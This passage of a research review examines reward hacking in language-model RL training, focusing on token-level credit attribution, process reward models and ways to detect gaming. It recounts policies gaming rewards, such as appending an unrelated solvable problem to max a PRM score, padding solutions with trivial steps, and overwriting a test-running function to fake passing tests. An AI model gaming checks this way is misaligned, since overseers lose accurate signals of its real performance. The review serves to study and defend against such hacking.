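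These are the clearest published examples of policies responding to how reward is distributed within an answer. Their rewards come from judgments of steps instead of an attribution of one score, so they aren't quite attribution gaming. But the same arithmetic applies to attributed tokens if the algorithm normalizes each token's reward before adding up the later ones, as *DeepSeekMath* does with step rewards. If two answers have the same total reward but one has four times as many tokens, training would favor the shorter answer when the total is positive and the longer one when it is negative. Grad2Reward avoids this by computing the reward-to-go before normalizing.

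A third formula from Rahman and colleagues, Selective Advantage, bases the reward only on the PRM's verdict. A token keeps its answer's advantage if the answer did well and the PRM judged the token's step correct, or if the answer did badly and the PRM judged the step incorrect. Otherwise, its advantage becomes zero. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training under this formula too.

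Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM struggled with long solutions and marked few steps in them as wrong. The masking also creates an imbalance. Suppose half the answers to a prompt succeed and half fail, with advantages of +1 and −1, and trivial steps appear equally often in both. In ordinary GRPO, the positive and negative updates to those steps cancel. With Selective Advantage, a trivial step that the PRM judges correct gets +1 in a successful answer and 0 in a failed one. Training therefore makes the step more likely, even though it has no effect on the verdict. This happens without any new reward because the masking removes the step's penalty in failed answers.

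### A process reward that outlasted its usefulness

In the cases so far, the policies wrote answers to fixed questions. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, a task that can take dozens of turns. In each turn, the model might inspect some footage, call a tool or work on the edit. A language model judged every turn, and the training objective combined this process reward with a score for the finished edit:

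A for a turn = A from the finished edit + λ × A from the process reward.

The process part compares a turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the score for the finished edit fell. The model inspected more footage and wrote longer reasoning, which are both useful up to a point, but it often used up its budget before delivering anything.

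| Training reward | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Finished edit only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| With process reward, λ fixed | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| With process reward, λ reduced to zero | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

In the last row, Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, then lowered it to zero over the next ten. The model kept most of its closer attention to the footage but finished far more of its edits. On the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions, even the fixed process reward scored 0.239, against 0.201 for rewarding the finished edit alone. Lowering λ raised the score to 0.293. The process reward therefore gave the model useful information early in training but became harmful when the model kept optimizing it.

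The process reward is added to the score for the edit. If the turns had instead divided that score, an attempt that delivered nothing would have had little or nothing to divide, and the policy could not have kept raising its total reward simply by doing more inspections. The division could still have favored inspections by giving them positive credit and other turns negative credit.

The table sorts the cases by whether the policy would still gain if the answers it was choosing between had equal totals.

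| Reward | What the policy learned | Gain with equal totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, TOMPA | Gibberish | No |
| PRM judgments combined into one score, Tiwari and colleagues | Elaborate errors, or one empty sentence | No |
| Sum of step rewards, Cheng and colleagues | Planning without solving | No |
| Share of correct steps, Rahman and colleagues | Many tiny steps | No |
| Recall of human critiques, Wang and colleagues | Likely adding or repeating critiques | No |
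| Process reward for turns, Zhao and colleagues | Inspecting without finishing | No |
| Selective Advantage, Rahman and colleagues | Many tiny steps | Yes |
| Normalized step rewards, Rahman and colleagues | One large step | Yes |
| Baseline subtracted at every step, Cheng and colleagues | One large step | Yes |

### Do sparse rewards leave fewer ways to cheat?

Researchers disagree about which kind of reward is more vulnerable to hacking. Yang and colleagues consider sparse rewards safer because they give the policy fewer things to exploit. *S2T-RLHF* argues that spreading a single score over all the tokens of an answer invites over-optimization. Any habit that happens to accompany high scores, like the closing ", mate" in the Canberra answer, could then spread.

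The failures of dense rewards support part of Yang and colleagues' argument. Each policy exploited the quantity its designer had added, such as the share of correct steps or the quality of individual turns. With the film trailers, removing the process reward partway through training undid most of the damage.

But policies can also hack a single score. In TOMPA, the policy had only one score to increase, and it did so by exploiting its freedom over the text. Rahman and colleagues also found a serious hack when they rewarded only the PRM's final verdict. After failing to solve a problem, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave the whole response the maximum score. With two kinds of PRM that judge solution steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. Training with a model that judged only the final answer also collapsed, but not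 until about step 400.

The remedy was a stricter format that allowed only one final answer and no text after it. With this rule, the policy trained on the best PRM averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for a policy trained on checked answers. Closing this one loophole made the difference between a useless policy and a good one, even though the reward was still a single verdict.

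A sparse reward can also reinforce lucky guesses. A model that only has to pick the better of two answers can be right half the time without understanding either. Wang and colleagues found that 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 44 percent of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, because the right number is hard to reach by accident. How easily a sparse reward can be exploited therefore depends partly on how many answers are possible.

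The evidence for *S2T-RLHF*'s position is weaker. TOMPA shows that a policy can badly over-optimize a score that all tokens share, but not that sharing the score caused this. In the film-trailer study, training on the finished edit alone raised scores on all four kinds of task and left almost no attempts unfinished. Two of the tasks use exact scoring rules, so the improvement on those two can't come from misleading a judge. But the training lasted only 50 updates, and over-optimization might have appeared later.

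A fair test would change only how finely the reward is divided, keeping the policy, problems and available loopholes the same. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, come closest to this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model overwrite the function that runs the tests and so appear to pass them. Their usual reward gives 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. They compared it with a dense reward that counts how many tests the program passes, and found no significant difference.

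This result does not settle the dispute, because the dense reward tested is still a single number shared by every token in the program. It distinguishes better between good and bad programs, but it does not show which parts of a program are good or bad. The loophole probably also works equally well with both rewards, since a policy that controls the test function can report that every test passed. The comparison therefore suggests that partial credit does not make this kind of cheating much more or less likely, but it provides little evidence about rewards for individual steps or tokens.

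It could also have missed a substantial difference. Wong and colleagues normally ran each experiment ten times. If all ten runs with one reward had ended in hacking, the difference would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level only if at least five of the ten runs with the other reward had ended without hacking.

Wong and colleagues saw one problem only with dense rewards. In two runs, one with the loophole and one without it, the answers suddenly became longer until every one reached the length limit. They suggest that, in some groups, partly correct programs received a more negative advantage than a long, meaningless response, so training made the meaningless response more likely. GRPO may have made this worse because it averages over the tokens of an answer, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad answer. The meaningless responses earned little reward, so the policy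 was not hacking. Dense rewards can therefore make training less stable even when they do not increase cheating.

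## How to detect that token rewards are being gamed

A policy that games its attributions could write answers that read normally, so the gaming may be harder to notice than gibberish or empty answers. Most existing tests check whether a higher score reflects a better answer. A test for attribution gaming must also check whether the policy benefits from how credit is distributed across tokens, and researchers have applied few such tests to attribution-based rewards.

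### Rewording the answers

Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy trained on a PRM's scores had learned to reason better or only to write in a style that the PRM rates highly. They took its answers to problems outside the training set, reworded them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded answers. This gives

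total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395,

gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169,

share of the gain due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

The calculation assumes that rewording an ordinary answer doesn't change its reward. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on other solutions. They used GPT-4o to reword each one and to confirm that the operations, results and logic stayed the same, and they inspected any pair whose scores differed by more than 0.5. With a larger PRM from the same family, rewording lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average. If rewording also lowered the reward of the starting policy's answers by 0.02, the style share would fall to 38 percent.

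The other 57 percent of the gain remained after rewording, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The policy's accuracy in training never rose much above 4 percent, so the PRM was probably overrating the content too. The test also can't detect an answer with no content, because any rewording of "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" is just as empty and would probably score just as well.

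To adapt the test to credit shares, researchers could keep the first part of an answer exactly as it is and reword only the rest. Let E be the share of credit on the unchanged part and R the score, and let E′ and R′ be the same quantities after rewording. If the whole score follows the credit shares, the reward-to-go at the start of the reworded part is R(1 − E) before and R′(1 − E′) after. The difference splits exactly into two terms:

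difference = R(E′ − E) + (R − R′)(1 − E′).

The first term comes from how credit is divided and the second from the score. Suppose the original answer scores 3.0 with 30 percent of the credit on the first part, and the reworded one scores 2.9 with 45 percent. The reward-to-go falls from 2.10 to 1.595. Of that drop, 0.45 comes from the division and 0.055 from the score, so the original wording helped the policy mainly by drawing credit away from earlier text.

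One such answer proves little, because even ordinary synonyms can rearrange an attribution. The warning sign would be a shift in the same direction across most of the trained policy's answers but not the starting policy's. The rewording must also change whatever the policy might be exploiting. Rewording that keeps every sentence break and closing phrase won't expose a policy that gains credit by splitting sentences or adding ", mate". Shortened and reordered versions could also be used, since Tiwari and colleagues found that shortening and reordering ordinary solutions changed the average reward by at most 0.04.

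### Comparing reward with quality

The studies of attribution-based rewards mostly compared reward with independently measured quality only after training, and Hu and colleagues evaluated only the last checkpoint of each run. Repeating the comparison during training shows when reward and quality diverge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4 as the judge. With a standard reward model and no KL penalty, the policy's win rate against its starting version fell markedly late in training.

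Because attribution gaming can occur without a gap between reward and quality, researchers could also track a more specific measure, the average reward-to-go at some point in the answer divided by the average score. In the earlier two-token example, this ratio rises from 57 to 90 percent as the policy shifts toward the worse closing token, while a plot of the score alone would look like ordinary training failure. The ratio can also rise for good reasons, such as when the policy learns to explain its reasoning before committing to an answer, so a rise is a reason to read the text more closely.

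### Comparing attribution methods

If a policy learns to exploit a quirk of one attribution method, that method's credit shares should diverge from other methods' shares on the same answers. But attribution methods disagree even when no policy is exploiting them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which median rank correlations between common methods were below 0.5. The paper adds that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity in the same way, including how they replace a missing feature.

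The choice of methods matters because two methods that barely depend on the model's output could agree with each other and both be wrong about what drives the score. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared how methods rank a text's tokens when used to explain different possible classifications of it. Raw attention gave nearly the same ranking every time, as did rollout, which combines attention across layers.

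A better comparison would change one thing at a time. P2T, from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, only estimates the effect of replacing a token with padding. Researchers could make the replacement in a sample of answers and measure the drop in score. If the estimate becomes less accurate during training, the policy may be moving toward text where the gradient is misleading. But both calculations use padding, so they could agree even if the policy is exploiting how the PRM scores padded text. To detect that, researchers would have to change the replacement token and keep everything else the same.

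When the policy's own weights compute the attribution, researchers can also run successive checkpoints on a fixed set of answers, so that any change in the tokens' shares of the reward must come from the weights. Some drift is normal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made small random changes to the attention weights of DistilBERT, a small language model, and the rankings of tokens in a sentence had an average correlation of only 0.637 across ten versions. A useful test would have to compare the drift during training with the drift from random changes of similar size.

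Another way to check an attribution is to replace tokens and measure the effect. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) did this for a method that divides an action's credit among its tokens. In actions with positive credit, replacing tokens with large shares reduced the agent's return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing tokens with small shares. Tokens to which the model gave low probability might matter more regardless of their share, so the study repeated the comparison among equally probable tokens, and the difference was still 10.2 points. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* replaced tokens at different positions in the reasoning for 70 mathematics problems. The rest of the reasoning changed more when the replaced token had received a lot of attention from later text.

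Repeating such a test during training would show whether high-credit tokens still affect the reward, but it would miss a policy that exploits an accurate attribution. In the two-token example, replacing the worse closing token might confirm that its 90 percent share is accurate, yet training would still favor that token.

### Where the credit goes

Researchers could also track how much credit goes to punctuation, closing phrases and filler. *CAST* (2026) provides a suitable measure, although it concerns distillation, in which one model learns from another. It divides each category's share of the credit by its share of the tokens. In one training answer, the ratio was 1.53 for content words, 0.79 for punctuation and 0.30 for digits and operators.

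This ratio can miss a policy that writes more of a favored token. If punctuation makes up 10 percent of an answer and has a ratio of 1.5, it receives 15 percent of the credit. If the policy raises punctuation to 20 percent of the answer and the ratio stays the same, it receives 30 percent. A monitor should therefore record the total share of credit as well as the ratio. It should also record the share each part of the answer receives, because the incentive in PPO comes from moving credit toward later tokens.

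The baseline has to come from the starting policy's answers. Attention can put much of the credit on a final full stop before any training, so a high share there is not evidence that the policy has learned anything. A policy could also learn to attract credit with ordinary words. DATC, the method of Hu and colleagues, fixes the weight of end-of-text tokens and certain line breaks at one, so monitoring those tokens would not detect this.

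### Shuffling the shares

Researchers could shuffle the credit shares within each answer as a control, as Hu and colleagues did with DATC's weights. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* used a looser control that enlarged the updates on randomly chosen tokens. On a number puzzle, accuracy was 52.6 percent with GRPO, 55.0 percent with random tokens and 63.1 percent with tokens chosen by the best attention-based method.

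Enlarging some updates without shrinking others makes the average update larger, which might explain part of the 2.4-point gain from random tokens. *ARCA* avoids this problem by making the weights in every answer add up to one. Shuffling the weights also avoids it, because their values stay the same.

With reward-to-go, shuffling removes most of the incentive to attract credit. In the two-token example, each token receives half the score on average, so the reward-to-go at the closing token is 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B, and training favors the better answer. An incentive to write more can remain, as in the Canberra answer. If the policy stops after "Canberra", the end-of-text token is the last of nine and its average reward-to-go is 3/9 = 0.33. If the policy adds ", mate" first, three of eleven tokens are still to come after "Canberra", and the average reward-to-go at that point is 9/11 =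 0.82.

Shuffling also removes any useful information in the attribution. If the shuffled run does worse, the real shares helped on balance, but the policy might still have been gaming them. If the shuffled run earns a lower reward but an independent judge rates it higher, the real shares led to some kind of hacking, and the other tests would be needed to identify which kind.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

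Miao and colleagues look for hacked answers in the reward model's internal representation. They train the reward model, called InfoRM, to compress each answer into a short list of numbers s that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They then record these numbers for answers written before reinforcement learning, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measure how far each new answer lies from them:

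D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little. If the original answers follow a normal distribution, the chance of a distance of at least D is easy to calculate. The method flags an answer when that chance is below 1 percent, and the fraction of flagged answers measures how severe the hacking is. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were clear outliers. In training with a standard reward model, the flagged fraction stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

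GPT-4 looked for known symptoms of hacking, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results do not show that the method detects unfamiliar hacks. The method also depends on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

Attribution gaming would probably escape this test, because InfoRM is meant to discard details that do not affect preferences. Such details, like a comma in place of a full stop or "hit" in place of "press", can still move credit. Researchers could instead calculate the distance using the credit shares themselves, such as those on punctuation and on the last part of the answer.

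Even then, flagging individual answers would work better for rare, extreme hacks than for small habits. Suppose the share on closing words is normally distributed and rises by half a standard deviation in every answer. The fraction of answers outside the 1 percent limits rises only to 2 percent, while the average over 1,000 answers moves by about 16 times its standard error. Averages are therefore better for detecting gaming, since a policy is more likely to learn common writing habits than strange inputs.

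### Searching for exploits directly

The tests so far examine what a policy has already learned. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) instead edits correct solutions to find weaknesses that a policy might exploit. An edit counts as an exploit if it makes the final answer wrong but raises the PRM's overall score. The search groups edits into five types and five sizes and keeps the most effective edit for each of the 25 combinations, so it doesn't return many versions of one trick.

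On grade-school mathematics problems, the search found 44 exploits of the Qwen PRM when the overall score was the mean of the step scores, but only one when it was the minimum. The successful edits added plausible checking steps after a wrong conclusion. If a solution has k steps with mean score r, and an edit adds m steps with mean score u, the overall mean changes by

m(u − r) / (k + m).

Adding four harmless steps that average 0.94 to four steps that average 0.70 raises the mean score by 0.12. The minimum score can't rise when steps are only added. Empty padding also worked, so the extra steps did not have to be persuasive.

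The number of exploits can be misleading because it doesn't show how much each one raises the score. Another PRM had exploits in every cell, but the largest raised the score by only 0.005, compared with 0.294 for the Qwen PRM. At the same search budget, random edits reached more cells than the more elaborate search.

Researchers also can't tell how severe the worst remaining exploit is from the fraction of cells they have tested and repaired, because that exploit may lie in a cell they missed. Shihab and Afrin show this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known weaknesses. After a search covered 96 percent of the cells and a simulated repair fixed them, the worst remaining weakness was still 62 percent as severe as the original worst.

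A guarantee requires a limit L on how fast the severity can change between similar attacks, and a distance r within which every possible attack has a tested neighbor. If no tested attack gains more than ε, then

worst possible gain ≤ ε + L × r.

With rough values for the Qwen PRM, this gives 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which is larger than any gain the search found. The figure falls to 0.02 only once the search has covered all 25 cells, and even then it does not apply to kinds of edit outside the grid. Shihab and Afrin present these figures as illustrations because they estimated L from the attacks they happened to find.

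Researchers could use the same search to look for attribution exploits by counting an edit as successful if it raises the reward-to-go where the edit begins but leaves the answer no better and its score nearly unchanged. Edits might include synonyms, sentence breaks and closing phrases. They could run the search on several attribution methods before training anything. It would show what a policy could exploit, but not whether a policy would learn to do so during training.

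| Test | Use so far | Use on attribution-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording answers | Policy trained on a PRM | Proposal |
| Reward against independent quality | Many kinds of reward | Used, mostly on finished models |
| Comparing attribution methods over training | Comparisons on fixed models | Proposal |
| Tracking credit by type of token | One answer in distillation | Proposal |
| Shuffled or random shares | Token weights in GRPO | Used for DATC and attention-based weights, but not with reward-to-go |
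| Outliers in the representation | InfoRM, with single scores | Proposal |
| Quality-diversity search | PRMs | Proposal |

### An experiment to isolate attribution gaming

A direct experiment would train copies of one policy with the same reward model, prompts and KL penalty, changing only how each answer's total reward is divided among its tokens. PPO should train each token on its reward-to-go with γ = λ = 1, so that discounting does not add its own effect.

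| Version | Division of the score | Can wording move credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | All at the last token | No |
| Shuffled | Real shares in random order | Only by changing the length |
| Real | Shares from the attribution method | Yes, in unknown ways |
| Planted | Real shares, plus a known loophole | Yes, in one known way |

The planted version tests whether PPO can learn attribution gaming at all. Researchers would choose a harmless phrase, such as "In short", that the starting policy already writes in about 5 percent of answers. Whenever the phrase appears, the program would move a quarter of the credit on the preceding text to the phrase and what follows. If an answer scores 3 and the preceding text has 60 percent of the credit, the reward-to-go at that point is 1.20 without the phrase and 1.65 with it. If the phrase lowers the score to 2.9, the reward-to-go is still about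 1.60. If the policy instead received a single score for the whole answer, using the phrase would reduce its reward by 0.1.

If the phrase spreads in the planted version but not in the others, the policy has learned to game the division of reward among tokens. Runs with smaller transfers would then show how strong the incentive must be for gaming to emerge. If the phrase does not spread even with a large transfer, gaming of real attributions is unlikely in runs of that length. The planted version would also show which of the proposed tests can detect gaming when it is known to be present.

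In the version with real shares, researchers wouldn't know in advance which habit to look for, so they would search for ones that spread during training and draw credit away from earlier text. They would then continue training two copies of the policy, one with the same division of reward and the other with a single score. If a habit fades only in the second copy, the division was sustaining it. If it persists in both, the reward model may overrate it, or the habit may lower the reward too little for training to remove it.

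People or a separate model would judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. The judges should compare checkpoints with equal average scores, so that faster learning in one version does not hide a loss of quality. Detecting a 55 percent preference with 80 percent power takes about 800 independent comparisons. If win rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points across training runs, as in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, detecting a difference of 3 points also takes about six runs of each version.

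## Properties an attribution needs before it can serve as a reward

Tests can catch a policy only after it has begun to game its reward. A designer could instead choose an attribution that a policy would gain little by gaming, and the failures so far suggest which properties such an attribution needs. Each property has a drawback, and some conflict with each other.

### A fixed total and an undivided part

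The token rewards of an answer should add up to its score, r₁ + … + r_T = R, regardless of the answer's length or how the policy splits it into steps. Otherwise a policy can get more reward by writing more text or more steps. This property is easy to enforce by dividing nonnegative shares by their sum.

A fixed total does not stop later tokens from taking credit from earlier ones, which is how the worse closing token won in the two-token example. Leaving part of the score undivided at the end of the answer weakens that incentive. Let P be the credit, in points of score, that a full division would give to the tokens already written, and let β be the fraction of the score that the method divides. The reward-to-go is

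G = R − βP.

A policy can therefore gain by moving credit off the earlier tokens, even if it loses up to β points of score for each point of credit moved. *SCAR* usually uses β = 0.8, so the policy can still gain while losing a lot of score.

R is the better answer's score, and ΔR is its lead over the other answer. When scores are positive and shares can't be negative, P lies between 0 and R, so any β below ΔR/R is safe. That limit is 0.2 for scores of 1.0 and 0.8, but only 0.01 for scores of 1.0 and 0.99. No fixed β is safe for every pair of answers, and a very small one loses most of the benefit of dividing the score. A developer could also lower β during training, much as fading out the process reward helped with the film trailers. RED needs no undivided part, because later words cannot change P, but it trained poorly in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

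### The sign and mean of the advantage, and a cap on each weight

A method that multiplies an answer's advantage A by token weights w_t can require that

w_t > 0 and (w₁ + … + w_T) / T = 1.

This preserves the sign and mean of A, so the attribution cannot make training favor one answer over another with the same score. As with DATC, however, training still makes a harmful word in a good answer more likely.

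DATC finds such weights by solving a small optimization problem for each answer. If d_t is the estimated benefit of making token t more likely, it maximizes

(A/T) Σ w_t d_t − (τ/T) Σ w_t log w_t.

The first term is the predicted gain in score, and the second penalizes unequal weights. The solution is DATC's softmax, where a higher temperature τ makes the weights more equal.

In a long answer, one token could still account for most of the update. Hu and colleagues therefore keep every weight between 1/λ and λ, using the lowest temperature τ of at least 1 that does so. They standardize the d_t within the answer and try τ = 1. If any weight is outside the limits, they double τ until all the weights are inside. They then halve the interval between the last temperature that failed and the first that worked 40 times, and use the upper end. The search succeeds because a higher temperature lowers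 the largest weight and raises the smallest.

Suppose a ten-token answer has an advantage of 1, and the standardized benefit is 3 for one token and −1/3 for each of the others. That one token's weight is 7.6 at τ = 1, which is above the usual limit of λ = 4, and 3.7 at τ = 2. The search settles at about τ = 1.86, where the token has a weight of 4 and each of the others has a weight of 0.67.

The cap only loosely limits what a policy can gain by attracting weight. When two tokens lead to good answers with different advantages, the token from the worse answer can still get the larger push. This happens if its weight is λ, the other token's weight is 1/λ, and the better answer's advantage is less than λ² times the worse answer's. That factor is 16 for λ = 4 and about 1.6 for CSCR's narrower weights.

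A tighter cap can also discard useful information. With λ at 2, 4 and 8, DATC's AlpacaEval win rate was 41.5, 49.6 and 46.0 percent. Loosening the cap beyond 4 did not help, so a moderate cap did not lower the win rate in this experiment.

Hu and colleagues also limit the effect of small score differences. If half the answers in a group score 3.0 and half 3.1, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Their version never divides by less than half of a fixed reward scale. That scale is 3.03 for the Qwen base model, so the advantages shrink to about ±0.03. A minimum divisor like this would also have limited the effect of GRIT's attention reward.

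### Stability when the wording changes

Two texts with the same meaning should have nearly the same credit shares. The usual way to make this precise is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast one quantity can change with another:

distance between attributions ≤ L × distance between texts.

If L were small, a policy could not move much credit by writing "hit" instead of "press". Ivankay and colleagues compared attacks using a ratio k, which estimates L. An attack can only give a lower bound on L.

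Their distance between attributions ranges from 0 to 1, so a bound with L = 30, the ratio they found for "hit", restricts attributions only when two texts are less than 1/30 apart. Changing "press" to "hit" already moves the text about half that far. The bound would allow any pair of attributions for two independently written answers.

The measure also ignores much of what matters for a reward. It uses the correlation between attributions, which stays the same if every token's credit doubles, and it treats all positions alike, whereas a policy gains when credit moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The formula for G suggests a more relevant condition. If any two answers with the same opening satisfy

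|P_A − P_B| ≤ L × |R_A − R_B|,

and βL is below 1, then the answer with the higher score also has the higher reward-to-go. In the two-token example, L is 3.1, which gives the same limit on β as before, 0.32. RED has L = 0. For attributions of finished text, the condition is extremely demanding, because two entirely different continuations with the same score would have to leave the same credit on the opening.

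Recent language models do not reliably meet even the weaker condition. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) trains a probe to find which turns of a conversation led a model to an unsafe answer. Rewording the user's turns without changing their meaning lowered the probe's F1 score for turns from 61.9 to 46.9 percent, although its score for shorter passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports only modest changes in its method's rankings under paraphrase. A developer could run a similar check on a reward model, for example by rewriting sentences from active to passive, matching up the tokens and comparing their rankings, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does.

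### Training and certifying stable attributions

Several groups have trained networks to have more stable attributions, usually by penalizing attributions that change when the input changes slightly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) continues this line of work. To use this approach for a token reward, the developer would have to train the reward model this way, and its attributions would still not be guaranteed to be stable.

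Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do provide a guarantee, for images. They first reduce an attribution to a yes-or-no question about each pixel: is it among the top K percent? They then add random noise to the image 100 times and recompute the attribution. If a pixel gets the same answer in clearly more than three quarters of the noisy copies, its status in the smoothed attribution cannot change for any image within a distance of

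σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10,

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because they estimate the proportion from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

The method works with any attribution, but it can often certify very little. Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on five image classifiers. For simple gradients and integrated gradients computed at the input, they could certify almost no pixels. RISE, which averages over many random masks, did best. Stable attributions were not always useful. At the last layer of one network, gradients were highly stable but located the relevant object no better than chance. Similarly, spreading credit evenly over an answer is perfectly stable but gives no information about which token mattered.

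The certificate is also too coarse for a reward. A token that stays in the top half could hold 6 percent of the credit or 60 percent. The certified distance is tiny. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of an image, each value can change by only 0.00026. Swapping one word for another usually changes a language model's input by far more.

Some certificates are designed for discrete changes to text. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same when listed synonyms replace any of the words. With eight synonyms for each of 50 words, that covers about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts, but none has an added closing phrase because the number and order of words are fixed. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) allows up to k characters to be inserted, deleted or replaced, so it covers adding ", mate" only if k is at least six. Both certificates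 concern the predicted label, not the attribution.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the features that an explanation marks as important, adds back a few of the others at random, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. About 740 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. On RoBERTa, a language model, the rate was nearly the same for all the methods tested, including one that chose features at random. Even a high rate would offer limited protection in training, because it is an average over random changes. If 1 percent of possible wordings move credit in a policy's favor, the policy can learn to repeat them.

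These guarantees all hold only in a small region around one text, so they don't cover a policy that writes entirely new text. GRPO, for example, might compare eight answers that share only their first few words. Certifying all eight would limit how much a small edit could move the credit within each answer, but not how much the credit could differ between answers. Certificates for text attributions might still help against the habitual use of synonyms, which is among the manipulations that training is most likely to find.

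### No credit for tokens that do nothing

If adding a token never changes the score, whichever other tokens are present, its credit should be zero, so that a policy gets no credit for padding its output with such tokens. Game theorists call this the null player property, and *SCAR* gives it as one reason for using Shapley values.

A softmax violates this property. Suppose one token has a coefficient of 3 and nine idle tokens have 0. The idle tokens together receive 9 / (e³ + 9), or 31 percent of the credit. If the policy adds 91 more idle tokens, the combined share of all 100 rises to 83 percent. When the score is positive and training uses reward-to-go, this increase encourages padding even though each idle token receives very little.

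Using Shapley values directly avoids the problem, and so does P2T's later formula if its estimates are accurate. DATC's minimum weight conflicts with this property because an idle token still gets at least a quarter of the normal update. This does less harm in DATC, since the updates tend to cancel when the token appears equally often in good and bad answers.

Even exact Shapley values can give credit to a word that is unrelated to quality. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that Shapley values, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the target but help a model correct for something else. Suppose friendly reviewers use more words of praise whatever they think of a film, and also tend to begin with "Hi!" A model that judges opinions by counting words of praise could become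 more accurate by subtracting a little for the greeting. "Hi!" would then receive negative credit, although it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Using this attribution as a reward would discourage a harmless word, even though the attribution is faithful to the model.

### Reliable comparison texts and a frozen model

Methods that remove words need the reward model to score the resulting texts sensibly. Ideally, *SCAR* would have the policy fill the gaps, so that the credit would no longer depend on how the reward model scores text with blanks. But using ten completions per partial answer would require ten times as many scores, as well as generating all the missing text.

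Training the reward model on incomplete text might take less compute. Jin and colleagues averaged predictions over randomly masked inputs and found that accuracy fell more gradually in transformers than in older image networks. They think this is because the transformers had been trained with random masking. A reward model would also need suitable target scores for incomplete answers, which ordinary preference data does not provide.

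The model behind the attribution should also stay frozen and separate from the policy, so that credit depends only on the text. DATC only partly meets this condition because its weights also use the policy's probabilities. But any quirks in a frozen model remain available for the policy to exploit throughout training, and the scores may become less accurate as the policy's writing moves away from the text the model was trained on.

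### The limits of complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how little can follow from an attribution having a fixed total. It covers attributions that are both complete and linear. A complete attribution adds up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline input. When the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear attribution gives each feature the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, as do *SCAR*'s exact Shapley values, with a blank answer as the baseline.

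Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and must decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. By the theorem, no decision rule can guarantee

P(correct if it raises the output) + P(correct if it lowers it) > 1.

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. The guarantee must hold for every model in a broad class that includes typical neural networks.

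An example with one feature shows why. Completeness fixes the feature's attribution at f(x) − f(b), where x is the input and b the baseline. If two models both output 0 at b and 3 at x, the attribution is 3 in both, even if one model is rising at x and the other peaked before x and is now falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with many features, because changing a model away from x can change the attribution without changing the model's behavior near x. Their proof uses continuous inputs, but they note that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

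The problem also occurs outside contrived models. For a simple family of random polynomials, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of how the output would respond to a change in a feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

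For Shapley-based rewards, it matters whether another word would have been better. Suppose an answer scores 3 with "Canberra", 2 with "Sydney" and 0 with a blank, and the other words earn nothing without a city. Both cities receive positive credit because the calculation compares each with a blank, not with the other. The policy can still learn to prefer "Canberra" by comparing sampled answers, but positive credit for "Sydney" does not mean it was a good choice.

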